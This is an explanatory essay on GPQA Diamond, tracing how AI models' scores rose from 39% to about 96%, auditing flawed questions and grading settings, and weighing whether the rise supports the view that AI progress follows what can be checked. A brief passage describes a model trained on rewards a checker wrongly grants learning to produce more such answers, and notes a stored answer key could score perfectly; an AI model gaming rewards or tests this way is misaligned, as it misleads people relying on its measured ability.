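# Multiple-choice science tests as evidence that AI progress follows what can be checked

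## GPQA Diamond and how its scores rose

GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. From late 2023 until 2026, AI developers used it as a standard measure of how well their language models handle science. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, meaning that a search engine should not be enough to find the answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 39% when the test came out. The best models now score about 96%. Most of the climb came after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

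A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of science but does not consistently respond to questions with answers. The developer then usually applies supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples without rewarding its own attempts.

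In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, each answer gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, so nobody has to read the answers. A program compares the final answer with an answer key or, if the task is to write software, runs the code on test cases.

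A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first prominent one, o1, and said that large-scale reinforcement learning taught it to catch its own mistakes and drop an approach that was failing. The announcement did not list the training problems or explain how OpenAI scored the attempts, so the idea that much of the scoring was automatic is a reasonable inference rather than a reported fact.

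### The questions and the people who tried them

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA in November 2023. They paid experts (people who held or were working towards a PhD in the subject) to write questions and attempt each other's. Two experts tried each question, and its writer could revise it once, after feedback from the first. Three skilled non-experts also tried each question, with unrestricted web access and a bonus for right answers, and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The project cost about $120,000.

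Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page reproduces a sample question about two quantum states, one lasting a billionth of a second and the other ten times as long. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a spread of energies, and for the shorter-lived of these two the spread is somewhat less than a millionth of an electronvolt. Only one of the four options, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger than that.

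The main GPQA set has 448 questions with four options each, so blind guessing earns 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the human scores that most accounts repeat, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The expert score covers every question that Rein's team collected, before any filtering, and is lowered by both flawed questions and experts' own mistakes. In a quarter of the cases where experts disagreed with the official answer, their comments described a mistake they had made. Counting those cases as agreement raises the expert score to 74%.

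Diamond is the subset of GPQA questions that passed a stricter filter. Both experts had to choose the keyed answer, or one had to choose it and the other had to have made a clear, demonstrable mistake. No more than one of the three non-experts could have answered correctly. This filter spoils the human comparison because it selects questions on which those particular experts did well and non-experts did badly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page nonetheless lists the 65% expert and 34% non-expert scores beside the 198 questions, as many others do.

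A fair comparison needs new test-takers, and OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. o1 was the first model to beat them. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, part of a public library of test code that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, lists the expert baseline as 69.7%. OpenAI wrote that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, which is a much narrower claim than being better than a PhD at science.

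### The scores in order

Most of the figures below are pass@1 scores, the share of questions a model gets right with one sampled attempt each. The alternative is to take the majority answer from many attempts, which raises some models' scores. In OpenAI's table, using the majority answer from 64 samples raises GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1% but barely changes o1's.

| Model | Date | Score | Whose figure |
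|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 39% | GPQA's makers, as Zollicoffer and colleagues report it |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 71.5% | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | 86.4% | Google |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87.5% | xAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.67% | Vals AI |
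| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.45% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

People took notice when the score rose nearly 27 points from GPT-4o to o1. Both scores come from the same developer's table, and the gain was largest in physics. Later gains look smaller, partly because there was less room to improve. GPT-4o missed about 98 of the 198 questions, o1 about 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview nine, so progress measured by wrong answers did not slow after 2024.

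Scores were rising before o1. GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not present as a reasoning model, scored more than 11 points higher than GPT-4. Scores have also risen for models with long reasoning switched off. In Vals AI's runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 67.42% without long reasoning and 75.25% with it. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 79.55% and 85.86%, so it did better without long reasoning than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with it. Extra thinking time during the test therefore cannot explain the whole rise. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed, because a model keeps what it learned in training when a user turns long reasoning off.

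### Can the published figures be trusted?

Several scores in the table were reported by the models' own developers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, compared such scores with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers. Treating its own scores as the true ones, it found that no published figure was further off than chance would explain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.7% in Epoch's runs against the published 71.5%, GPT-5 84.5% against 85.7%, Grok 4 87% against 87.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8% against 86.4%. The largest overstatement was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

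A check like this could easily miss a three-point exaggeration, because it uses eight models and each score has a margin of error of two to three points. An exaggeration that small hardly matters next to a rise of more than fifty points.

Differences in test settings explain conflicting scores for the same model better than dishonesty does. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported 65% for the October 2024 version, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in how the two ran the test. The gap was larger for GPT-5.1, for which Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% in December 2025 and Vals AI recorded 86.62%. The most likely reason is that the Inspect Evals settings allowed less reasoning. Its GPT-5.1 run took about two minutes, whereas its run of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 92.9%, took seventy.

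The grading program gives no credit for a correct answer unless it appears in a set format, such as "Answer: B". Epoch AI found that three older models scored between 13% and 15%, well below the score expected from guessing, solely because their answers were in the wrong format.

### Flawed questions and the ceiling

Some of the 198 questions are probably faulty, since two experts can agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 new validators, 17 with PhDs in a relevant field, check all of Diamond. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the new validators disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. Seven questions are 3.5% of the test, so if the answer key is wrong on all seven, a model that always gave the scientifically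 correct answer would score around 96.5%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for flawed questions by analyzing models' answers. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. The paper uses it to find questions on which weak models answer almost at random while strong models settle on an option that the key marks as wrong. Six of the 165 Diamond questions in the data, or 3.6%, fit this pattern. The similarity to the experts' 3.5% is suggestive but proves little, because GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting, and strong models may be choosing them by mistake.

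GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, missing about seven questions, which puts it at or within noise of the test's ceiling. On a test this short, the standard error at that score is about 1.5 percentage points, so the order of the leading models means very little.

A score well above 96% would also be possible, but much of the extra would come from guessing what a mistaken question-writer had in mind. One GPQA physics question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although only a quantum channel (a process that acts on states) has such operators, and one of the question's coefficients is wrong. Experts could still reach the keyed answer by working out which option met the necessary conditions.

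### Similar tests

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam. It has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Each question has ten options instead of MMLU's four, so guessing gets 10% right. MMLU scores had little room left to rise by the time reasoning models arrived. In OpenAI's September 2024 table, GPT-4o scores 88.0% on MMLU and o1 scores 90.8%.

*SuperGPQA* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, covers 285 graduate disciplines, including light industry and agriculture. Its 26,529 questions are all multiple-choice, with nearly ten options on average. Many began as open-ended textbook problems, for which annotators wrote the options. DeepSeek-R1 had the best early score, 61.82%, against 44.40% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The makers found that when several strong models chose the same wrong option, the cause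 was often a faulty solution on an exercise website, which the models seemed to have memorised. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that the answer key to a suspect Diamond question is wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Most ask for a short written answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

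This exam had faulty items as well. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a project in which experts rechecked the questions and repaired those they could. The exam's makers have since released their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Models answer in their own words, and a second language model checks whether each answer matches the stored one. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%.

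Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and considers its design, text-only questions with answers that are easy to grade, obsolete. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists it as a legacy test, along with MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 77.3% is no longer evidence of what AI can do, though it is still useful as a record of what changed and when.

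That record matters because of the checkability thesis, the claim that how fast reinforcement learning improves a model at a task depends mainly on how easily and reliably attempts can be checked. GPQA Diamond is about as easy to check as a test can be, since a program only has to compare one letter with another. Yet Rein's team built it to measure expert knowledge and judgment in science, which are hard to check. Does the steep rise in scores support the thesis, count against it, or do neither?

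## What is checkable: the question, the test or the skill

An answer to a GPQA question is easy to check only because someone has already recorded the correct one. The checkability thesis is about whether a developer can easily check a model's attempts during training, and a test can be easy to grade without being evidence of that.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, stated the thesis as "verifier's law" in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He wrote that how easily developers can train AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He uses "proportional" loosely, since neither ease nor verifiability has a unit.

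Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Scalable: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks how good the solution really is.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

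With an answer key, checking a response to a GPQA question is about as fast and scalable as checking can be. In the test setup that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, a program finds the capital letter after the word "ANSWER" and compares it with the key. An ordinary laptop can do that for thousands of responses a second. Most of the questions also have an objectively correct answer, though later validators doubted the keyed answers to a few.

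Noise is more of a problem. The program ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct derivation. If a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, it will score about 55%, and more than a quarter of its correct letters will be lucky guesses. If it knows 90% of the answers, lucky guesses make up less than 3% of its correct letters. So the noise is worst when a model knows little and has the most to learn.

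An answer to a single GPQA question is either right or wrong, so the question gives no continuous reward. Wei's remedy is to average the results over many examples. The average is a smooth score for the model, but it does not rank different answers to the same question. An answer that is wrong only because of an arithmetic slip still gets zero, the same score as a nonsensical answer.

Even so, a GPQA question with an answer key easily counts as verifiable by Wei's standard. Four of the five properties hold well enough, and Wei accepts averaging as a substitute for the fifth.

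### Doing the expert work in advance

Multiple-choice science tests are easy to check mainly because they come with an answer key. Without one, a physicist checking a proposed answer to a hard question would often have to work through the whole problem. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to check once the answer is known, and a programming problem is easy to check once someone has written enough test cases. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players is useful, but a checker would still have to look up an obscure name.

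Another copy of the post, on a page headed *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, calls the principle "verifier's rule". It says the rule also covers physical problems, such as finding a better catalyst, if someone designs a way to measure the results quickly and at scale.

GPQA's answer key is preparation of this kind. Rein's team paid for the experts' work once, and comparing a response with the key now costs almost nothing. Expert judgment was still necessary, but it happened before any model took the test.

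Preparing a question can take much longer than that. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to evaluate. After a trial, an examiner could write a multiple-choice question about the result, and a program could grade the answers instantly. The question would be as checkable as any in GPQA, but testing another diet would still take years.

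A program can establish with certainty that a response matches GPQA's answer key, but whether the key is correct depends on the experts who wrote it. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) defines a verifiable domain as one with a procedure that takes any problem and any proposed solution, always finishes, and returns 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. Without such a procedure, developers can still train on problems that come with reference solutions, but they have to assume the source of those solutions is reliable. GPQA's key is a set of reference solutions.

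A more abstract definition hides this dependence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task fully verifiable if the question completely determines the answer, in which case a perfect checker "exists trivially". The checker exists in the mathematical sense, which doesn't require anyone to have built it. Physics determines the answer to a well-posed GPQA question even if nobody has worked it out, but grading a test requires a checker that people can use.

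### What the answer options do

GPQA's makers asked people not to post its questions online. One of its physics questions, with the numbers changed, shows how answer options make a question easier to grade.

An atom has two excited states. One has a lifetime of 2×10⁻¹⁰ seconds and the other a lifetime of 5×10⁻⁹ seconds. What could the energy difference between them be, if a physicist can clearly tell them apart? A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread, or width, of about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 6.58×10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds (eV·s). The two widths are:

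- Shorter-lived state: 6.58×10⁻¹⁶ ÷ 2×10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 3.3×10⁻⁶ eV
- Longer-lived state: 6.58×10⁻¹⁶ ÷ 5×10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.3×10⁻⁷ eV

The larger width sets the limit, so any difference well above 3×10⁻⁶ eV is a correct answer, including 10⁻⁴ eV, 0.02 eV and 1 eV. Physicists could disagree about a difference of 5×10⁻⁶ eV, because it is only one and a half times the larger width and may not be enough to tell the states apart clearly.

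Now suppose the question offers four options: 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻⁸, 5×10⁻⁷ and 3×10⁻⁴ eV. Only the last is large enough. Someone who considered only the longer-lived state might choose the third, because it is nearly four times that state's width. With these options, the right answer is a single letter instead of any value in an unlimited range, and none of the options is borderline.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this in general terms. Each question has a set of correct answers, and grading a free-form answer (one written without seeing any options) means deciding whether it belongs to that set. A multiple-choice question shows the model one correct answer and several wrong ones, and the model only has to tell them apart. This is usually easier, and models score considerably lower without the options.

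Some GPQA questions have only one right answer even without options. If the energy question asked for the width of the shorter-lived state, the answer would have to be about 3.3×10⁻⁶ eV, and a grader could compare a free-form answer with the key. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted Diamond into a free-form test, using GPT-4o to separate questions with one right answer from questions where any answer that meets a criterion is right. For a question with one right answer, they used the keyed answer as the reference. For a question with a criterion, GPT-4o extracted the criterion from the written explanation and checked that the keyed answer met it.

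That check can catch a criterion that is too strict but can easily miss one that is too loose. If GPT-4o had extracted "greater than 10⁻⁷ eV" for the energy question above, the keyed answer of 3×10⁻⁴ eV would have passed, but so would the wrong answer of 5×10⁻⁷ eV.

Chandak and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping a question only if two human annotators both thought it was specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. This left 126 of the 198 Diamond questions. The annotators may have misjudged some, since deciding whether an answer is unique can take expertise. Still, a sizeable minority of Diamond questions probably have one clear answer only because of the options.

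### Using a key and judging without one

A single right answer can be worded in many ways, so comparing a free-form response with an answer key takes some understanding. In answer matching, a second language model receives the keyed answer and decides whether the response means the same thing. A judge without the key has the harder job of deciding whether the response is true.

Chandak and colleagues tested grading models on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can grade reliably. Access to the answer key mattered far more than the model's size. They scored each model's agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key.

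The researchers compared automatic graders with human graders on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. When strong models judged answers without an answer key, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. The human graders relied on the key because the questions covered too many specialities for them to judge the answers without it.

In the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability*, Yegon Kim explains why an answer key helps so much with competition mathematics. A final answer alone contains little evidence of whether it is right, so checking it without a key is almost as hard as solving the problem. Checking is easier when the working is included. Kim calls the key "privileged information" because the grader has it during training, but it isn't available when someone later uses the model on a new problem.

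Some problems are easy to check without an answer key, such as whether a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how accurately language models solve various tasks with how accurately they check solutions. Sudoku was among the tasks that were easier to check relative to solving, whereas checking a matrix multiplication has no similar shortcut. Two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and GSM8K, were in the same group as Sudoku, so Kim's "almost as hard" may be too strong for some mathematics.

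Matching answers against a key can even be less accurate than checking the physics. A grader that compared free-form answers to the energy question with the keyed answer of 3×10⁻⁴ eV would reject 1 eV, which is correct. A grader could check either answer without a key by dividing ħ by the lifetime, but this requires knowledge of the relevant physics that matching against a key does not.

### A scientific task with no key

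Scientists often have to judge whether an experiment's design supports its conclusion. For example, a team might report that a drug improves memory in mice after treated mice did better in a maze than untreated mice, but the two groups lived in separate rooms. One reviewer might think the separate rooms ruin the experiment, because a difference in noise or light could explain the result. Another might accept the conclusion with a caveat, because the rooms were very similar and the effect was large.

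There is no stored answer to check this against. More experts could read the paper, but that would take them hours and they might disagree too. The task therefore does badly on Wei's first four properties. It may do better than a GPQA question on the fifth, because reviewers can often say which of two designs is stronger even when they disagree about whether either is good enough.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a short proof that no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate if qualified judges would still disagree after considering everything relevant. For example, if 70% of reviewers would accept the mouse study and 30% would reject it, any single verdict contradicts some of them. With the reviewers' verdicts as training rewards, the same answer would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not.

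Developers can try to build a checker where none exists. For open-ended science, they often use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response. For computer tasks, *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checking programs automatically, since most tasks collected from real use come without one. Even when a program can inspect a task's results, the checker may still be unreliable. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work, automatically written checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official checkers more often accepted wrong ones.

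An examiner could also turn the mouse study into a multiple-choice question by asking which of four features most weakens the conclusion. If the answer key listed the two groups' separate rooms as the correct choice, a program could grade the answers. But test-takers would know from the question that the study had a weakness, and they would have only four features to consider. The reviewers had to notice the problem themselves and decide how much it mattered.

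### From one question to a skill

The mouse example shows that a question can be checkable when the skill behind it is not. When Chen and colleagues sorted about a million science questions for training, they counted a question as "verifiable" if a fixed rule could check its reference answer, such as a number, a formula or a multiple-choice letter. About 461,000 questions qualified, and they labelled the other 545,000 open-ended. This is a sensible way to decide which questions a program can grade, but it would classify the mouse study as open-ended if it were an essay question and verifiable if it were multiple-choice, even though the experiment and its possible flaw are the same.

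A whole test is as easy to grade as its questions, but its score can be misleading even when every answer is graded correctly. A program could score 100% on GPQA Diamond without any scientific knowledge if it stored the answer key, which fits in 50 bytes because recording one of four letters takes two bits.

The skill is what lets a person or a model answer questions that are not on the test. To infer skill from a Diamond score, one has to assume that the model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. Researchers can test that assumption by writing new questions with a new answer key. To infer that the model has a scientist's judgment, one also has to assume that those who do well on such questions tend to do well in real scientific work. More multiple-choice questions cannot establish that, because someone has to evaluate the real work too.

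### Checking in training and grading afterwards

The checkability thesis is about training. During reinforcement learning, each verdict helps to change the model, whereas a verdict during evaluation only contributes to a score. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. For tasks that do not allow this, he expects progress to depend on generalization from other training or on weaker methods such as imitation.

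Training requires checking far more answers than evaluation does. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 questions and sampled eight answers to each, so every batch had 8,192 answers to check. The human graders in Chandak and colleagues' experiment spent more than a minute on each response, even with an answer key. At that speed, one person would need more than 136 hours to grade one batch.

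Evaluation can rely on experts because there is much less to grade than in training. Epoch AI gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. A panel can do that for a handful of problems but not for thousands of answers per training batch, so people may be able to evaluate a skill long before it is practical to reward it in training.

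If training rewards a model for answers that the checker wrongly accepts, the model will learn to produce more of them. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' behavior, therefore recommends extra measurements for any score used as a training reward, such as comparing the checker's error rate on attempts from the beginning and end of training. Multiple-choice answer keys hold up well under training because clever wording cannot make a wrong letter match the key, but they do reward lucky guesses.

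GPQA's multiple-choice format makes the test easy to grade, but it doesn't show which kinds of question a model practised in training. A developer might have trained the model on hundreds of thousands of science questions with answer keys, used reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, or used no reinforcement learning at all. In each case, the grading program would check the model's answers against the same 198 letters.

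Easy grading makes training on similar questions more likely. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy calls benchmarks "almost by construction verifiable environments" and argues that developers inevitably build training tasks that resemble them. If experts can write 198 physics, chemistry and biology questions with an answer key, a developer can collect many more for training. Establishing whether a particular developer did so, and how much it helped, requires evidence about the training itself.

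The same gap weakens some of the evidence for verifier's law. Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, few popular benchmarks are hard to verify, which leaves little to compare the solved ones with. AI might have improved just as quickly on tasks that nobody turned into a popular benchmark, and the list of solved benchmarks would look the same.

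## Two opposite arguments from the same scores

The rise in GPQA scores looks like evidence for the checkability thesis if one considers the test's answer key, but evidence against it if one considers the science being tested. Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy, who both support the thesis, argue from AI progress in general. The two arguments below therefore apply their reasoning, and that of their critics, to GPQA.

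### The argument for the thesis

1. GPQA's questions are keyed (they come with an answer key).
2. Scores jumped when developers began training models with verifiable rewards.
3. That training caused the jump.
4. So checkability drove the progress.

The timing roughly fits the claim that AI progress follows what can be checked. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, described a "big spike around o1". He also said that o1 immediately saturated some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard, while GPQA had room left for about another year. Both GPQA and those mathematics tests have answer keys, so ease of grading can't explain why GPQA lasted longer. Something else, such as what the models practised, must also matter.

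It is harder to say whether the training caused the jump, because scores were already rising before o1 and developers were changing other things at the same time.

Even if it did, the conclusion wouldn't follow. GPQA is easy to grade, but the tasks used to train the models may have looked nothing like it. The conclusion also needs a comparison, because the thesis is about why models improve faster at some tasks than others. A rising score on one easily checked test doesn't show how fast models were improving at hard-to-check tasks. If they had become better at reviewing experiments just as quickly, checkability would have made no difference to the pace.

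### The argument against the thesis

1. The skill behind the test is expert knowledge and judgment, which nobody can check cheaply.
2. GPQA scores measure that skill.
3. The skill improved because developers trained models on other tasks, which a program could check.
4. So progress is not confined to what can be checked.

The first two premises are hard to accept together. If the skill is the kind of judgment a reviewer uses to decide whether a flaw ruins an experiment, it is hard to check, but a program that compares answer letters probably doesn't measure much of it. If the skill is only answering difficult science questions, the scores measure it well, but developers can check it easily by collecting more questions with answer keys.

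Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, which is how far a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

Burnham argues that a high GPQA score means that a model can solve a self-contained graduate-level science problem, and that how much this helps a working scientist is a separate question. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable. If told in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, Adamczewski would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy than had appeared by the time models scored around 50%. Businesses can be slow to adopt a useful tool, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the models' skill, but it suggests that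 people read more into the test than its questions justify.

The third premise is a claim about transfer, meaning improvement on a kind of task that was not in the training data. The premise fails if the models were trained on science questions with answer keys, because the gain would then have come from training on the same kind of task.

### Where the arguments really conflict

Most of these premises can be true together. As Yegon Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability*, an answer key is available in training but not afterwards. A developer can therefore rely on keys throughout training and still produce a model whose answers to new questions take a lot of work to check.

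The two causal premises can also both be true. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could have caused the jump in GPQA scores by teaching models to reason more carefully about everything, including science.

The two arguments make different assumptions about the training data. The claim that GPQA scores rose because GPQA's own answers can be checked requires that developers trained on questions much like GPQA's. The claim that the rise shows progress spreading beyond the checked tasks requires that they trained on something else. A developer may well have done both, in which case the useful question is how much each contributed to the gain.

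The amount of transfer also matters. In an invented case, reinforcement learning raises a model's mathematics score by 30 points, and points on different tests are comparable. If the model's scientific judgment improves by 28 points, the developer needed checkable problems to get started, but the unchecked skill improved almost as fast as the checked one, so the thesis is wrong about speed. If it improves by 5 points, the thesis looks right. People often defend the claim that what can be checked improves fastest with evidence for a different claim, that reinforcement learning needs something to check.

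### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

The strong version of the checkability thesis is that reinforcement learning improves only the skills that developers can check, and the weak version is that it improves those skills faster than others. One clear gain on an unchecked skill would refute the strong version. Any number of such gains would be consistent with the weak version, as long as they were smaller than the gains on checked skills.

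Taken literally, verifier's law implies the strong version, because a task that couldn't be verified at all would be impossible to train if ease of training were proportional to verifiability. But *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. This is a claim about relative ability. Wei's explanation also fits the weak version. When checking is quick and accurate, training can adjust the network many times, and each adjustment carries a lot of information about what worked.

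Karpathy's 2025 essay *Verifiability* is more clearly on the weak side. He writes that verifiable tasks "progress rapidly", possibly past the best human experts, while many others "lag by comparison". The fast group includes mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer. The slow group includes creative and strategic work and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense. GPQA could go in either group because its questions have correct answers but also require a lot of real-world knowledge.

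The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a comparison Karpathy made in 2026. OpenAI's free voice mode answered easy questions badly, while its best paid coding model could spend an hour successfully restructuring a whole codebase. This is poor evidence that AI progress follows what can be checked, because the voice mode was running an older model. A fair comparison would give the same model both kinds of task.

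Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the strong version. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he said that developers already see "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He expects more by analogy with pretraining. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow body of text, and it did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalized much better. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize better too as it spreads from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

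Even so, Amodei was more confident about coding than about planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, because those are hard to verify. He thereby conceded much of the weak thesis. Patel objected that people get better at things whether or not anyone can check the results, so anyone who stresses verification must doubt that the models generalize. Amodei answered that generalization comes in degrees.

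*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes a similar middle position. It holds that developers need verification for the tasks they train models on, and that the resulting models often do well on other tasks too, though not as well as on the ones they were trained on.

A different objection is that checkability is the wrong variable. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), points to computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and programs. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet progress had been much slower than in coding. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel on copies of the same situation. Coding projects are easy to copy, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's real website because Amazon would block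 them, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of labor.

This is a good objection to Wei, whose five properties concern checking solutions and leave out how hard it is to attempt them. It is weaker against Karpathy, who already requires that a model be able to start again and make many attempts. Patel also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, so computer use is not a clear counterexample to either. GPQA's questions are pure text, which makes them easy to check and easy to attempt thousands of times, so its scores can't show which property matters more.

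None of these writers clearly defends the strong thesis. They disagree about how far unchecked skills lag behind and about whether broader training will close the gap. Patel calls the second an open empirical question.

### How much a steep rise is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The odds on the first hypothesis after the observation should equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

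The first hypothesis here is the weak checkability thesis. The rival hypothesis is broad capability growth, the view that models improve at about the same speed on most intellectual tasks, whether or not the results are easy to check. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

If the thesis holds, a steep rise on GPQA is very likely, say 0.9, because the test is so easy to check. But if capability is growing broadly, a steep rise is also likely, say 0.8, because a science exam is among the things that would improve. The calculation is:

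- Likelihood ratio: 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125
- Odds, starting from even: 1 × 1.125 = 1.125 to 1
- Probability of the thesis: 1.125 ÷ (1.125 + 1) ≈ 53%

So someone who began undecided should still be nearly undecided after seeing one of the steepest rises in the history of AI testing.

Suppose the same models had improved much less on scientific work with no answer key. That result might have a probability of 0.8 under the thesis and 0.3 under broad growth. The ratio is about 2.67, which would raise the probability of the thesis from 50% to 73%. This gap would be stronger evidence for the thesis than the GPQA rise, even though it is less likely under the thesis than the rise was.

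A flat line on GPQA would also have been more informative than the rise. With the same starting figures, a flat line has a probability of 0.1 under the thesis and 0.2 under broad growth, so it would have lowered the chance that the thesis is true from 50% to 33%. The rise that did occur is consistent with the thesis, but also with broad growth.

The biggest jump came just when reasoning models arrived, but that timing doesn't justify much of a cut to the 0.8 probability under broad growth. Reinforcement learning that improved reasoning across the board would have produced a jump at the same moment. A supporter of the thesis might still argue that 0.8 is too high. If the probability were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.8 and the probability of the thesis would be 64%.

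Adding similar tests doesn't help much either. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise a 50% probability to 76%. But GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA have similar questions and the same models take them, so a model that improves on one will probably improve on the others under either hypothesis. Treating each result as independent would count much of the same evidence repeatedly.

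### Which tests become popular

The long list of solved benchmarks is weak support for the thesis because, by Wei's own account, tests that are hard to grade are less likely to become popular. This selection effect would fill the list mostly with easy-to-grade tests even if the thesis were false.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. In 81.3% of them, at least some of the scoring relied on exact matching, which compares a response directly with a stored answer. Human ratings contributed to the scoring in 13.0%, and only 1.8%, about eight papers, relied on them alone. The review doesn't weight papers by popularity, so it can't confirm Wei's remark directly, but it does show how few hard-to-grade tests existed that could have become popular.

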